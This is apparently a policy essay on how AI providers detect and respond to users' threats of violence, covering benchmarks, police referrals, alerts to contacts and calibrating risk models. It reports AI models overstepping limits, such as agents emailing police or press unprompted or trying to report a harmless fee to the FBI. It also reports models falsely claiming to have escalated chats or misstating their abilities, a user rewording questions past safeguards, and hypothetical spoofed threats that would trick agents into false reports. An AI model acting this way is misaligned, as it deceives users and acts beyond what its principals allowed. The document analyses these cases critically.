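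*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, November 2026), the newest of the four studies, is about signs of trouble that a user scatters through an ordinary conversation. The researchers worked with three mental health support workers in London. They wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend, then added five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version all five hints came in the last message, and in the other they came one at a time. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations and counted how often the final reply met the standard the support workers had set.

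| Model | Hints together | Hints scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

None of these users threatened anyone, but signs of violence can also be scattered over several days. A user might describe a grievance on Monday, ask about a gun cabinet on Wednesday, and bring up a colleague's shifts on Friday. None of the four studies tests a model on signs scattered like this.

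The Claude models came first in two of these tests but did poorly in DelusionEval, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was far ahead. This may be partly because the studies tested different versions of the models. Each study also used a judge from the model family that won, and in Peart and colleagues' study that judge was a Claude model. Favouritism is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 87 to 3 per cent, and one of the researchers scored 80 of the replies herself and agreed closely with the judge. It is more likely that the tests measure different abilities, in which case a provider's good score on one test is weak evidence of how its models would do on the others.

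Neither of the last two studies tested the apps that people use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates for noticing risk that emerges over time, and some of these may work only inside ChatGPT. But an app can also do worse than the model alone. GPT-4o behaved better in the replay than the chatbots had in the original logs, though the researchers picked those excerpts partly because the chatbots behaved badly in them.

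### Ending the chat

There is a case for ending the conversation, because long conversations weaken safeguards and some chatbots encourage violence. OpenAI's plan to have ChatGPT end chats that fixate on violence would at least stop the assistant from making things worse. It would also prevent the user from rehearsing a grievance with the assistant indefinitely.

In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but told them not to when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. If the assistant ends the chat at that point, it can't ask about any weapon or suggest calling a friend, and a user who already feels that nobody will listen loses another listener. The user can also start again in a new chat or with another chatbot that has no record of the threat.

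A first threat is a poor reason to end a chat. There is much better reason to end it when the user has ignored the assistant's questions and keeps asking for practical help with carrying out the threat, or when the assistant has started to play along. Even then, the provider could instead limit the chat to safety and how to reach help. If the provider does end the chat, the last message should give an emergency number, and the user should be able to reopen the page to find it.

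OpenAI has not said how many chats it expects to end, and according to Bot Mutiny it is still working out how to recognise warning signs reliably. Parents with linked accounts get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, but alerts for a temporary pause were still in development in October. Until those are available, ChatGPT could shut a teenager out without any adult at home knowing why.

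### Should the model itself contact the police?

In an ordinary chat, the model cannot contact anyone. If an agent can send email or make calls, someone has to decide whether it may use them to report a user's threat.

The main argument for letting the assistant report threats itself is speed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read. If a user writes at 6:30 that he is leaving to shoot someone at seven, there may be no one else who could report it in time. People also expect a confidant to act. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her, but it also did not report the danger, which a human therapist would have been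 required to do.

A therapist who reports a threat knows the patient, can telephone a relative first, and answers to a licensing board, whereas a model has only the text it was given. Because attackers are so rare, most of a model's reports would be false alarms, and no one else would check them first. People could also trigger false reports on purpose. A housemate could type a threat on someone else's account, or a stranger could send an email that reads like part of a murder plot, hoping that the recipient's agent will call the police. The result would be a hoax call like the one that led to Andrew Finch's death.

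Early tests of agents gave reason for caution. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation in which models ran a vending-machine business, one Claude model acted as though it had closed the business, wrongly treated a continuing $2 daily fee as a crime, and tried to report it to the FBI. In tests Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of their systems and emailed the press and police when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to act boldly.

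OpenAI and Anthropic both now tell their models not to report people to outsiders on their own initiative. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, bars them from pursuing goals that nobody has given them. The 2025 versions include, as an example, acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. Anthropic's constitution says a model could, in principle, be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission once it has exhausted other options. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has not set up ways to handle such reports. Claude may object, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has opened to it. These passages are mainly about whistleblowing, but they would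 also cover calling the police about a user's threat.

The two documents may differ more on what the model should volunteer to the user. Peart and colleagues note that Anthropic asks Claude to offer information the user would want and to protect the user's interests, while the Model Spec says the assistant must never override what the user or developer has asked for. They suggest this might explain why GPT-5.5 carried on with the recipe and Claude more often stopped to ask, but they can't confirm that from their data.

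The companies are right, for now, to forbid the model from calling the police on its own. A threat at 6:30 is a reason for the provider to have a person on duty then, with an urgent queue that the model or a classifier can send conversations to. The model can still tell the user to call emergency services, or place the call if the user asks it to. A school could also authorise its own assistant to alert a named counsellor, who knows the student and can check before calling anyone else. If the model runs on the user's own computer, no provider is watching, so the model could still refuse to help but nobody else would learn of the threat.

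An agent has more to refuse than a chatbot does. It should not look up the target's address, order ammunition, book a car or send the threatening message, and it should tell the user why it has stopped. Secretly sabotaging the task would be dishonest, and the user might finish it by hand without the agent having asked what was going on.

### "Will you report me?"

A user who has just admitted to having a gun may well ask this. "No, this stays between us" is false at any provider that reviews chats. "I can't report you" may be true of the model, but it misleads if the company can. The model usually doesn't know whether a classifier has flagged the conversation or whether anyone will read it, so it should say so:

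"I can't contact the police from this chat, but I can't promise you it's private. The company that runs me can review conversations, and it sometimes tells the police when it thinks someone is in danger. I don't know whether anyone will read this one. I'm asking about the gun because I want both you and Kyle to be safe tonight."

The model can give this answer only if the provider has told it the policy. Without that information, models may make things up. In 2025 ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Canadian user who was experiencing a delusion, that it had escalated his conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. In DelusionEval, Grok 4.20 misrepresented its abilities in 66 per cent of replies in the excerpts chosen to test for this, and GPT-5.4 did so in 5 per cent. A false "I've alerted someone" could be as harmful as a false promise of secrecy, because a frightened relative might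 believe it and not call the police.

If the assistant is honest, some users will stop talking, and a few of them will be dangerous. But many therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session and still hear about violent thoughts. Blanchard and Farber's study of therapy clients also gives some reason to think that people confide more when they understand what the consequences depend on. If a provider lets its assistant lie, people will find out the first time a chat appears in court, and users will then have no reason to believe the assistant when it tells the truth.

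The assistant's questions gather evidence against the user, whatever their purpose. A prosecutor would want to ask "Do you mean it?" and "Do you have a gun?", and in Florida the answers could help build a felony case from an angry outburst. American police must warn suspects in custody before questioning them, but that rule does not bind a company's chatbot. An answer such as "God, no, I'm just furious" can also help clear the user by giving a reviewer a reason to close the case.

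The assistant should ask only questions whose answers would change what it says or does next. If a user threatens to shoot someone, the assistant needs to know whether the gun is within reach, but not everything the user has ever wanted to do to that person. Police who have questions for a user should ask the user directly, and the provider should refuse to have the assistant ask on their behalf.

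Giving the user a legal warning before asking about the gun would probably end the conversation at the worst moment. A short notice shown to all users before they type anything would be fairer, because they could still decide what to confide. Asking about the gun would also be easier to defend if the law limited prosecutors' use of referred chats, as Cheon and colleagues propose.

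## From automated flag to police referral

A threat typed to ChatGPT reaches the police only after software has flagged it and people at OpenAI have read it. OpenAI has described these stages more fully than the other large American providers have. Details of two of its referrals, one in Florida and one in Brazil, have since become public. In both cases, the user had been confiding in ChatGPT for about two months before local police saw the messages.

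### The stages at OpenAI

The table summarises the process in OpenAI's April 2026 notice on community safety.

| Stage | Who decides | What they have to go on | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known material | The user's messages and behaviour | A flag or no flag |
| Human review | Reviewers trained on OpenAI's policies | The flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time | Dismissal, lower priority, a ban or further investigation |
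| In-depth investigation | More specialised staff, with mental-health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | More context, and "structured criteria" for grading the risk | A referral, or a lesser step such as a ban |

The notice says that OpenAI aims to ban users immediately after finding a bannable offence, but the notice sets no time limit for reading a flag or finishing an investigation. In self-harm cases, OpenAI tries to complete a review in under an hour before it alerts a contact the user has chosen, according to a company page that Cheon and colleagues quote. A threat to kill someone else tonight needs a review at least as fast.

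Detection misses dangerous users whose messages look harmless. The Star reported that OpenAI found Matthew Livelsberger's questions about explosives only after the Las Vegas truck explosion, when an investigator looked him up. One question was about Tannerite, which American hobbyists buy legally to make targets that explode when hit. A classifier sensitive enough to flag him for that question alone would also flag many hobbyists.

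Human reviewers can lose context. OpenAI doesn't say in its notice how far back they read. If a role-play began 200 messages earlier, a reviewer who reads only the last 50 will just see a user describing a murder. OpenAI also has users all over the world, and a reviewer working from a translation may mistake a common curse for a plan.

Reviewers also get tired. In the earlier invented example, about one flagged user in 1,100 was a future attacker, so a reviewer who read 100 accounts a day would see one about every 11 working days. The rest would be people such as novelists, angry employees and frightened relatives. In experiments with X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare, and the same probably happens with threats. A team with a backlog, as OpenAI's reportedly had, will be tempted to read less of each conversation.

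Few cases reach the in-depth investigation, where staff have more time and expertise but still can't search a user's house for a gun. The notice doesn't name who makes the final decision to call the police, which is the point in dispute in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

If a reviewer dismisses a flag and leaves no record, the next reviewer has to judge the account without that history. Ten weak flags in a month may matter more than one strong flag, so a dismissed flag should stay attached to the account for a limited period, with a note of why the reviewer closed it.

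A ban has worse side effects. Banned users learn that the company has noticed them, possibly before the police have spoken to them. They may then delete evidence, move to another assistant or, at worst, attack sooner. OpenAI also loses track of the user, as it did with Van Rootselaar. It says it tries to close a banned user's other accounts and stop new ones, but a person with a new email address and a different phone can be hard to recognise. A provider considering a referral should decide whether to make one before banning the user, and agree the timing of any ban with the police. Until then it can restrict what the assistant will answer and leave the account open.

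OpenAI can also restore access, and users can appeal for it. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI restored her stalker's full access. She says his messages plainly showed he was unstable, and that he had used ChatGPT to produce a report that named her. No court has tested these claims yet. Still, whoever reviews an appeal should see the user's whole file, because a user who wants an account back will probably write a calm appeal.

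### Darren Zhou

In March 2026 a 21-year-old woman in Palm Beach County, Florida, ended a six-month relationship with Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs. She did it by phone because she feared his reaction. Zhou began writing to ChatGPT about the breakup, and soon about raping and killing her. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), which draws on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant, describes one plan in which he would wait with flowers in her gym's car park and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. By May he was also threatening her family, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a summary of USA Today's reporting.

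OpenAI's software flagged Zhou's chats, and the company reported them to the FBI after human review. About six days before the arrest, the FBI gave two months of records to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. Local police identified the woman from the records and went to check that she was safe. They learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts since the breakup. One read "Cant wait to smell you", according to court documents cited in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). She had saved screenshots. Detectives compared the texts with the chats, judged the threat credible and arrested Zhou on 29 May.

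Zhou spent two days in custody before posting bail of $100,000. Prosecutors charged him with three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all three. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. He may not contact the woman or own a gun, and he must complete a course on domestic violence. His lawyer said he had no criminal record and had never owned a gun.

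Of the publicly known referrals, this one has the strongest evidence of having helped someone. The woman already feared Zhou, but she could not have known that he was describing her murder to a chatbot. The officers who visited her learned within days that he was also harassing her, which OpenAI could not have found out from the chats. Nobody can show that he would have killed her, but even if the murder plan was a fantasy, the referral did some good because the stalking was a crime.

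Zhou's case did not settle whether words typed to a chatbot count as a criminal threat in Florida. The police relied on his messages to the woman as well as those to ChatGPT, and because he pleaded guilty, no court had to consider the ChatGPT messages on their own. The case therefore produced no ruling on this question that would help or hurt the Florida woman who threatened the sheriff's office in a chat with Claude.

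It's also unclear whether OpenAI acted in time. Zhou wrote that he would kill the woman "by the end of this month". Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates that threat to March. If that is correct, his deadline had passed more than seven weeks before the sheriff's office saw the message. If he wrote it in May, deputies arrested him two days before the deadline. OpenAI has not published when it first flagged the account or when it called the FBI.

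### The Brazilian farmer

Over nearly two months, the 36-year-old farmer whom OpenAI reported in Brazil told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son and himself. He had almost no contact with the boy beyond paying maintenance, which police think he resented. He wrote that he had offered a man 50,000 to kill them both, but that the man refused because one of them was a child. He also asked about poisons, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get round ChatGPT's safeguards, according to investigators quoted in BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026).

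OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The ministry's cybercrime unit passed the case to police in the state of Espírito Santo, who arrested the farmer three days later, on 19 June. They had given the case priority because they believed he meant to kill his son before the 20th. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that officers approached him as he left work and that he did not resist. He admitted the chats but denied intending to kill the boy.

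The evidence made public so far doesn't support the claim by Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, that officers had corroborated everything OpenAI gave them. A search found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which police took as a possible sign that the user planned suicide. Neither shows a plan to kill a child. The user's lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, said that if talking nonsense to an AI is a crime, everyone will go to jail. Brazilian law usually treats a crime as committed only once someone has begun to carry it out, so it matters legally whether the user really contacted a hired killer. Investigators were still examining his phone in September to find out.

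The farmer was released after 54 days because the investigation was taking too long. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged him, though he still had to stay away from the boy and the boy's mother.

OpenAI was right to report him, whatever is found on the phone. It knew of an identifiable child, a claimed attempt to hire a killer and apparently a date, and it could not check any of this. Brazilian police could investigate, but keeping him in custody for almost eight weeks while they did so is harder to defend, especially when an order to stay away from his son was available.

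Zhou and the farmer both threatened identifiable people and described how those people would die. Both cases would probably have met the stricter rule that OpenAI applied in June 2025, so they are poor evidence about the looser rule it has used since.

### Which agency and which country

Both reports went through the FBI, which can find the right local force in the United States and has contacts abroad. American law also makes disclosure to an American agency simpler. But each handoff takes time. In Brazil, the information passed through three organisations before it reached the officers who made the arrest, and by then the 20th was only four days away. If someone says he is leaving the house with a gun, the provider should call the emergency dispatcher where he is and tell the FBI afterwards. To do this, the provider needs emergency contacts for each country and a way to locate the user,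 because his internet address may point to the wrong city.

If the user and the target live in different places, the provider may have to make sure the police in both places know about the threat. Police near the user can look for a weapon, while police near the target can warn and protect that person.

The consequences of a false alarm also depend on the country. In April 2026 French police arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. They found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, and the man, who had a psychiatric history, was hospitalized involuntarily. This account comes from Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*, an aggregator's summary, which also says the FBI detected the exchange and alerted the French. The FBI presumably learned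 of it from OpenAI.

French prosecutors closed that case, a Florida prosecutor filed felony charges in another, and Brazil detained a man for weeks without charge. The facts and the law both differed, and OpenAI controls neither. Some governments torture suspects or execute people who threaten officials, and a provider should be much slower to send them a user's name. None of the documents that Cheon and colleagues studied sets different criteria for different countries.

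### What to send, and the missing replies

A referral needs the user's identity and likely location, the threatening messages with their times, and anything that identifies the target. It should also include any evidence that the user may not carry out the threat, such as a later message retracting it, and list what the reviewers could not establish.

Cheon and colleagues would limit a referral to the minimum needed to prevent the harm and leave police to get the rest through legal process. This protects the user's other secrets, but reviewers should be careful about cutting out talk of suicide. The farmer had written that he was thinking of buying a gun and shooting at the police so that they would kill him. Officers need to know that before they approach such a man, even if the provider would never report suicidal thoughts alone.

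In both cases, the police reportedly received only the user's half of the conversation. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* quotes the Palm Beach Post as saying that Zhou's logs did not contain ChatGPT's responses. Andrade said the same of the Brazilian records, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's report. OpenAI did not explain the omission when the BBC asked for a statement.

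A user's messages can be misleading without the assistant's replies. Suppose a man writes, "Friday, after she finishes work." He may be answering "When could you talk to her calmly?" or "When will she be alone?" The assistant may also have been playing a part in a story. A deputy who read Zhou's messages concluded that they went beyond vague venting and showed rehearsal and planning. He may well have been right, but he could not see which details, if any, ChatGPT had supplied. Maíra Fernandes, a Brazilian criminal lawyer, told the BBC that investigators need the entire exchange, partly to find out whether the chatbot steered it.

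Privacy is a weak reason for leaving out ChatGPT's replies, since the user's own messages are the sensitive part. OpenAI may have left the replies out because they could embarrass the company or help people who sue it. Florida is already criminally investigating whether ChatGPT played a role in the Florida State University shooting. No public evidence shows that this was the motive, but a company with so much at stake shouldn't decide alone which half of a conversation the police see.

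Police can often recover the assistant's replies later with a warrant or from the user's phone, but by then they may already have made an arrest. The better rule is to send each threatening message with the replies immediately before and after it, and to keep the full conversation so that a court or defence lawyer can ask for it.

### Telling the target and telling the user

OpenAI left it to the police to contact Zhou's former girlfriend, and that worked well. Officers could establish that they had the right woman, ask what she knew and explain how to get protection. An email from a technology company saying that someone plans to kill you looks like a scam, and it may reach the wrong person. The provider should still tell the police everything it knows about the target and ask them to confirm that they have reached that person. If the police don't confirm this and the threatened date is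 close, the provider should call them again, and then try another agency.

Users who face arrest will learn of the referral from the court papers, but someone whom police quietly check and clear may never learn of it, even though that person has the most reason to complain. Five of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data. Google and Meta say that if an emergency delays this notice, they will give it afterward. None of the six promises to tell users when the company itself initiates the disclosure.

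Telling a user about a police referral immediately could ruin an investigation or put the target in danger. Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend telling the user once the risk has ended, and recording the reasons for any delay. Even months later, a stalker who learns about a referral may blame the target, so the provider should check with the police before notifying the user. The provider should notify the user by a fixed date unless the police give a reason to wait, because without a deadline it will keep postponing the notice.

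### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

When a case is worrying but too weak to refer to the police, a parent or friend might help. Companies now offer alerts to such contacts, but mostly for self-harm. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, introduced in May 2026, lets an adult user name someone in advance. If OpenAI's software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify that person, and a small team reviews the case before OpenAI sends an alert. The alert contains no chat details or transcripts. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the chats, but they can receive an alert by email, text or push notification if software and reviewers detect acute distress.

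Meta began a similar scheme to alert parents in July 2026. Before an alert goes out, staff check each chat that Meta's software has flagged. If the teenager's meaning is ambiguous, Meta's policy is to "err on the side of caution and alert the parent".

Such alerts could also be useful for threats against others when the contact can remove the danger. A father who learns that his son has talked about shooting classmates can lock up the guns that evening, without an arrest or a criminal record. He can also tell the provider or the police things that the chat doesn't reveal.

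But the contact may be the person under threat. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school. An alert might have led her mother to seek help, or it might have started a confrontation at home with nobody else there. A trusted contact named two years ago may be the partner whom the user now wants to kill. In an abusive home, a teenager may be writing about hurting a violent father, and alerting the father when in doubt could get the child beaten.

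A reviewer should therefore check the conversation for any mention of the contact before sending an alert about violence. If the contact is a target, a suspected abuser or someone who shares the grievance, the provider should choose another adult or go straight to the police. The provider should also tell whoever it alerts to take steps such as securing weapons and calling the emergency number if the user leaves, and advise them not to confront the user alone. If an attack is imminent, an alert can only supplement a police referral, because the contact may be asleep.

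### What six companies disclose

Cheon and colleagues examined what the public can learn about how an automated flag leads to a police referral. In October 2026 they collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and pages on government requests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 documents against eight criteria for a justified referral.

A referral that fails a "required" criterion can't be justified. It can depart from a "presumptive" criterion only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. "Recommended" criteria add protection but aren't essential.

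| Criterion | Strength | What the companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to such harm |
| 2. Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent harm |
| 3. Identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | No company requires this |
| 4. Decision based on facts in the conversation, made by a human, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI says that humans decide, and no company publishes the deciding factors |
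| 5. Suitable recipient, with police only for risks to others | Recommended | Only OpenAI keeps self-harm cases from the police |
| 6. Minimum necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft says that it limits what it sends |
| 7. Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not applicable to companies |
| 8. Notice to users | Required before any referral, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI publishes both its procedure and its criteria, and no company promises notice after a referral |

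Three researchers independently judged each company on eight points, counting the two kinds of notice separately and leaving out the seventh criterion. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements, and they decided the rest by majority. They followed guidelines written by their own team, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently but gives little evidence about whether the guidelines are right.

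OpenAI's favorable assessment depends on which of its documents governs. Its safety notice refers to imminent and credible harm to others, while its privacy policy lets it share data with governments for purposes that include protecting its rights or property. The researchers gave priority to provisions specifically about referrals. If the general provisions govern instead, OpenAI no longer counts as limiting referrals to serious or imminent harm, and Microsoft no longer counts as limiting what it sends. The findings about targets, deciding factors and later notice are the same either way.

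The lack of a target requirement is the least troubling of those three, because police can act without a named victim. Keeping the deciding factors secret does more harm, because a reported user can't argue that the company broke its own rule.

A company may also do more than its policy states. Anthropic's documents don't state that a human decides on referrals, yet human reviewers reportedly read the Florida woman's messages before Anthropic alerted the police. Writing that practice down would take little effort and would commit Anthropic to it when its reviewers are short of time. OpenAI could likewise add a sentence to its privacy policy saying that it makes referrals according to the safety notice. It updated the policy in September 2026, more than four months after publishing the notice, but left the broad wording in place.

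## Training a calibrated judgement

A model learns to judge threats by training on past cases labelled with the right answer. Providers can seldom use the natural label, which is whether the user went on to attack someone, because attacks are rare, nobody tells the provider what most users went on to do, and any response may change what the user does.

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that Darren Zhou claimed in his chats to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. Police arrested him and he attacked nobody, so a training set labelled by outcomes would list him as harmless. From enough such cases, a model would learn that the most alarming users are safe, when some were safe only because police reached them first. Leaving out everyone the police visited would remove most of the alarming cases.

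Until providers have better records, they have to train mainly on experts' ratings of how dangerous a case looks.

### How far to trust expert ratings

Experience may improve judgement less than we might hope. In *Assessing threats of violence*, 44 threat assessment professionals, 44 university students and 45 other people rated pieces of information in three invented cases. The three groups gave strikingly similar ratings, although the professionals agreed more with one another. Written cases may not test what professionals do best, such as working out what else to ask, but an AI assistant reading a chat log is also judging a written case.

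Researchers for CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, interviewed 13 professionals about the same anonymous threat letter and found that their practice also differed, though they had 18 years' experience on average. A shared checklist seems to help. In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, assessors using a checklist for violent extremism scored 0.81 for agreement on their final judgement, where 1 is perfect. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, raters agreed very well on whether a case was low, moderate or high risk but hardly at all on some individual items. A provider should therefore give its raters a common list and trust their overall ratings more than their answers on each item. Even then, five experts can make the same mistake, and the model will learn it.

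At least three professionals should rate each case independently, seeing only what a reviewer would have seen at the time. They should rate seriousness, imminence and the best response separately. Dana's former husband may be serious about his threat without being about to act on it, and a single "risk" score would hide that. For seriousness, the provider should ask raters to estimate the probability of a specific outcome, such as the user badly injuring or killing someone within a year if nobody intervenes.

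Experts will often disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins.

The provider should keep that disagreement. Suppose five professionals estimate the chance that the user who describes school shootings will carry out an attack, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 10 and 40 per cent. A majority vote on whether he is dangerous would probably record "no" and lose the fact that one expert was alarmed. The average, 11 per cent, is far above what most of them think. If the provider keeps all five numbers, it can train the model to predict the whole spread, and a wide predicted spread is a reason to look for more facts before acting.

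Areias and colleagues kept each psychologist's rating when they analysed the chatbots' replies, but to measure detection they counted a conversation as risky if any one rater flagged any part of it. This rule guards against misses but produces false alarms. If each of five raters independently flags 5 per cent of harmless conversations by mistake, 23 per cent of them will get at least one flag. The psychologists also agreed less about harm to others than about self-harm, so the problem is probably worse for threats.

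Users could also rate themselves. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026), 180 people with experience of suicidal thoughts, partner violence or substance misuse rated how much danger they had once been in. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet read summaries of those experiences and mostly came close to the people's own ratings, though they did worse on suicide. But those people were answering a research survey about their past, while a user whom police have just visited has good reason to say the threat was a joke.

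### Conversations to learn from

Flagged chats from real users are the most realistic training data, but each outside expert who rates a chat is one more person reading a private conversation. To protect users, the provider can delete the chats after a fixed period and replace names and places, as long as it does so consistently enough for raters to recognize the same person across chats. Flagged chats contain only what the existing classifier caught, so a model trained on them alone will miss the same kinds of threats. The provider therefore also needs some unflagged chats, including those of users who turned out to be dangerous.

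Public datasets don't adequately cover threats to harm others. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) has clinician labels for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse, but no category for a user who threatens someone. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) includes "violent thoughts", but its three examples are a person with an urge to hit someone "even though I don't want to", a person scared by imagining it, and a person who worries about snapping. All three sound more like intrusive thoughts than threats. A model that learned the category from these examples could treat people frightened by their own thoughts as typical dangerous users.

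Invented dialogues avoid the privacy problem and can show a threat developing over many messages. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 real cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three of them involving homicide. They varied the user's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios, each of which gets worse in stages. In one, a teenager's quarrel with his parents over screen time turns into talk of removing obstacles. Another model then labelled each chatbot reply as making things better or worse, but it was given only a description of the scenario, not the earlier messages. Its labels would therefore miss that a reply which looks kind by itself is the tenth in a row to agree with the teenager. The invented users' threats also come from a language model, and real users may make threats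 differently.

Matched pairs are the best way to teach a model which facts matter. Each pair is two conversations that differ in only one fact, and experts rate both without knowing they are paired. The pairs below are invented.

| Message | What differs in the second version | Expected change in seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to kill my brother, he ate my leftovers." | Earlier that day, the user said he had bought a gun after a fight with his brother | Much higher |
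| "I keep picturing myself stabbing my son." | "It makes me sick" becomes "It calms me down" | Higher |
| "My boss will pay for this." | Capital letters and swearing | None |
| "I'm going to kill my brother, he ate my leftovers." | Earlier that day, the user said he had bought a gun for the deer season, as he does every year | Little or none |

The last pair stops the model from treating "bought a gun" as a new keyword. The provider can get more pairs by asking experts, after each rating, which single fact would have changed their mind.

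### Measuring calibration with the Brier score

The usual way to check a model's stated probabilities against what happens is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the user attacked and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's stated probability of an attack, *p*, and the outcome, which is 1 if the user attacks and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A model that states 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the user attacks and 0.64 if the user doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating the risk makes the expected score worse.

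This invented example assumes that a model sorts 1,000 flagged users into three groups and that the provider learns what each of them later did.

| Group | Users | Attackers | Stated probability | Brier score | Corrected probability | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 4 | 20% | 0.043 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Middle | 180 | 9 | 60% | 0.350 | 5% | 0.048 |
| High | 20 | 8 | 95% | 0.543 | 40% | 0.240 |
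| All | 1,000 | 21 | | 0.108 | | 0.017 |

The model ranks users well. Its area under the curve is 0.84, higher than the pooled results for the clinical instruments. The correction doesn't change that figure because it keeps the groups in the same order. But before the correction, the model's probabilities are far too high. With a referral threshold of 1 per cent, the provider would report all 1,000 users, 979 of them harmless. After the correction, it would report 200, including 17 of the 21 attackers.

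A model that gave everyone a probability of zero would have a Brier score of 0.021, about five times better than the uncorrected model and almost as good as the corrected one. When attacks are rare, a Brier score therefore means little except in comparison with the score for giving everyone the same probability.

### Correcting probabilities that are too high

Training data usually contain far more threats than real chats do, because a model needs many examples of both kinds. If half the training cases are dangerous, the model will behave as though half of all users were. Prior correction adjusts for this by working in odds:

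$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{stated odds} \times \frac{\text{odds in real use}}{\text{odds in the training data}}$$

If a model trained on such data outputs a 90 per cent probability that a user is dangerous, the odds are 9 to 1. If one flagged user in 1,000 is dangerous, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, or about 0.9 per cent. If one in 100 is dangerous, the corrected probability is about 8 per cent, so the correction depends on the provider estimating the base rate accurately. It also assumes that the harmless chats in the training data resemble those in real use. If the training set used recipes and the real chats include crime novels, the corrected probability will still be too high.

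A model's probabilities can also be too extreme in both directions, such as 99 per cent or 1 per cent when they should be closer to 50. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the logarithm of the odds by a constant called the temperature. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the best results on cases held back from training. At a temperature of 2, 99 per cent becomes about 91 and 1 per cent becomes about 9.

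Temperature scaling can't correct for training data that overrepresents threats, because it moves every probability towards 50 per cent. In the table, it would raise the low group from 20 to 33 per cent, but the true figure is 0.5 per cent. The developer should first set the temperature on held-out cases with the same mix as the training data and then apply the prior correction.

Even a careful correction can only calibrate the model to the labels it has. If those labels are expert ratings and experts overestimate violence tenfold, the model will too. The provider can detect that error only from outcomes, so it needs to learn what happened to at least a sample of flagged users and record who intervened and how.

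### Keeping the probability apart from the response

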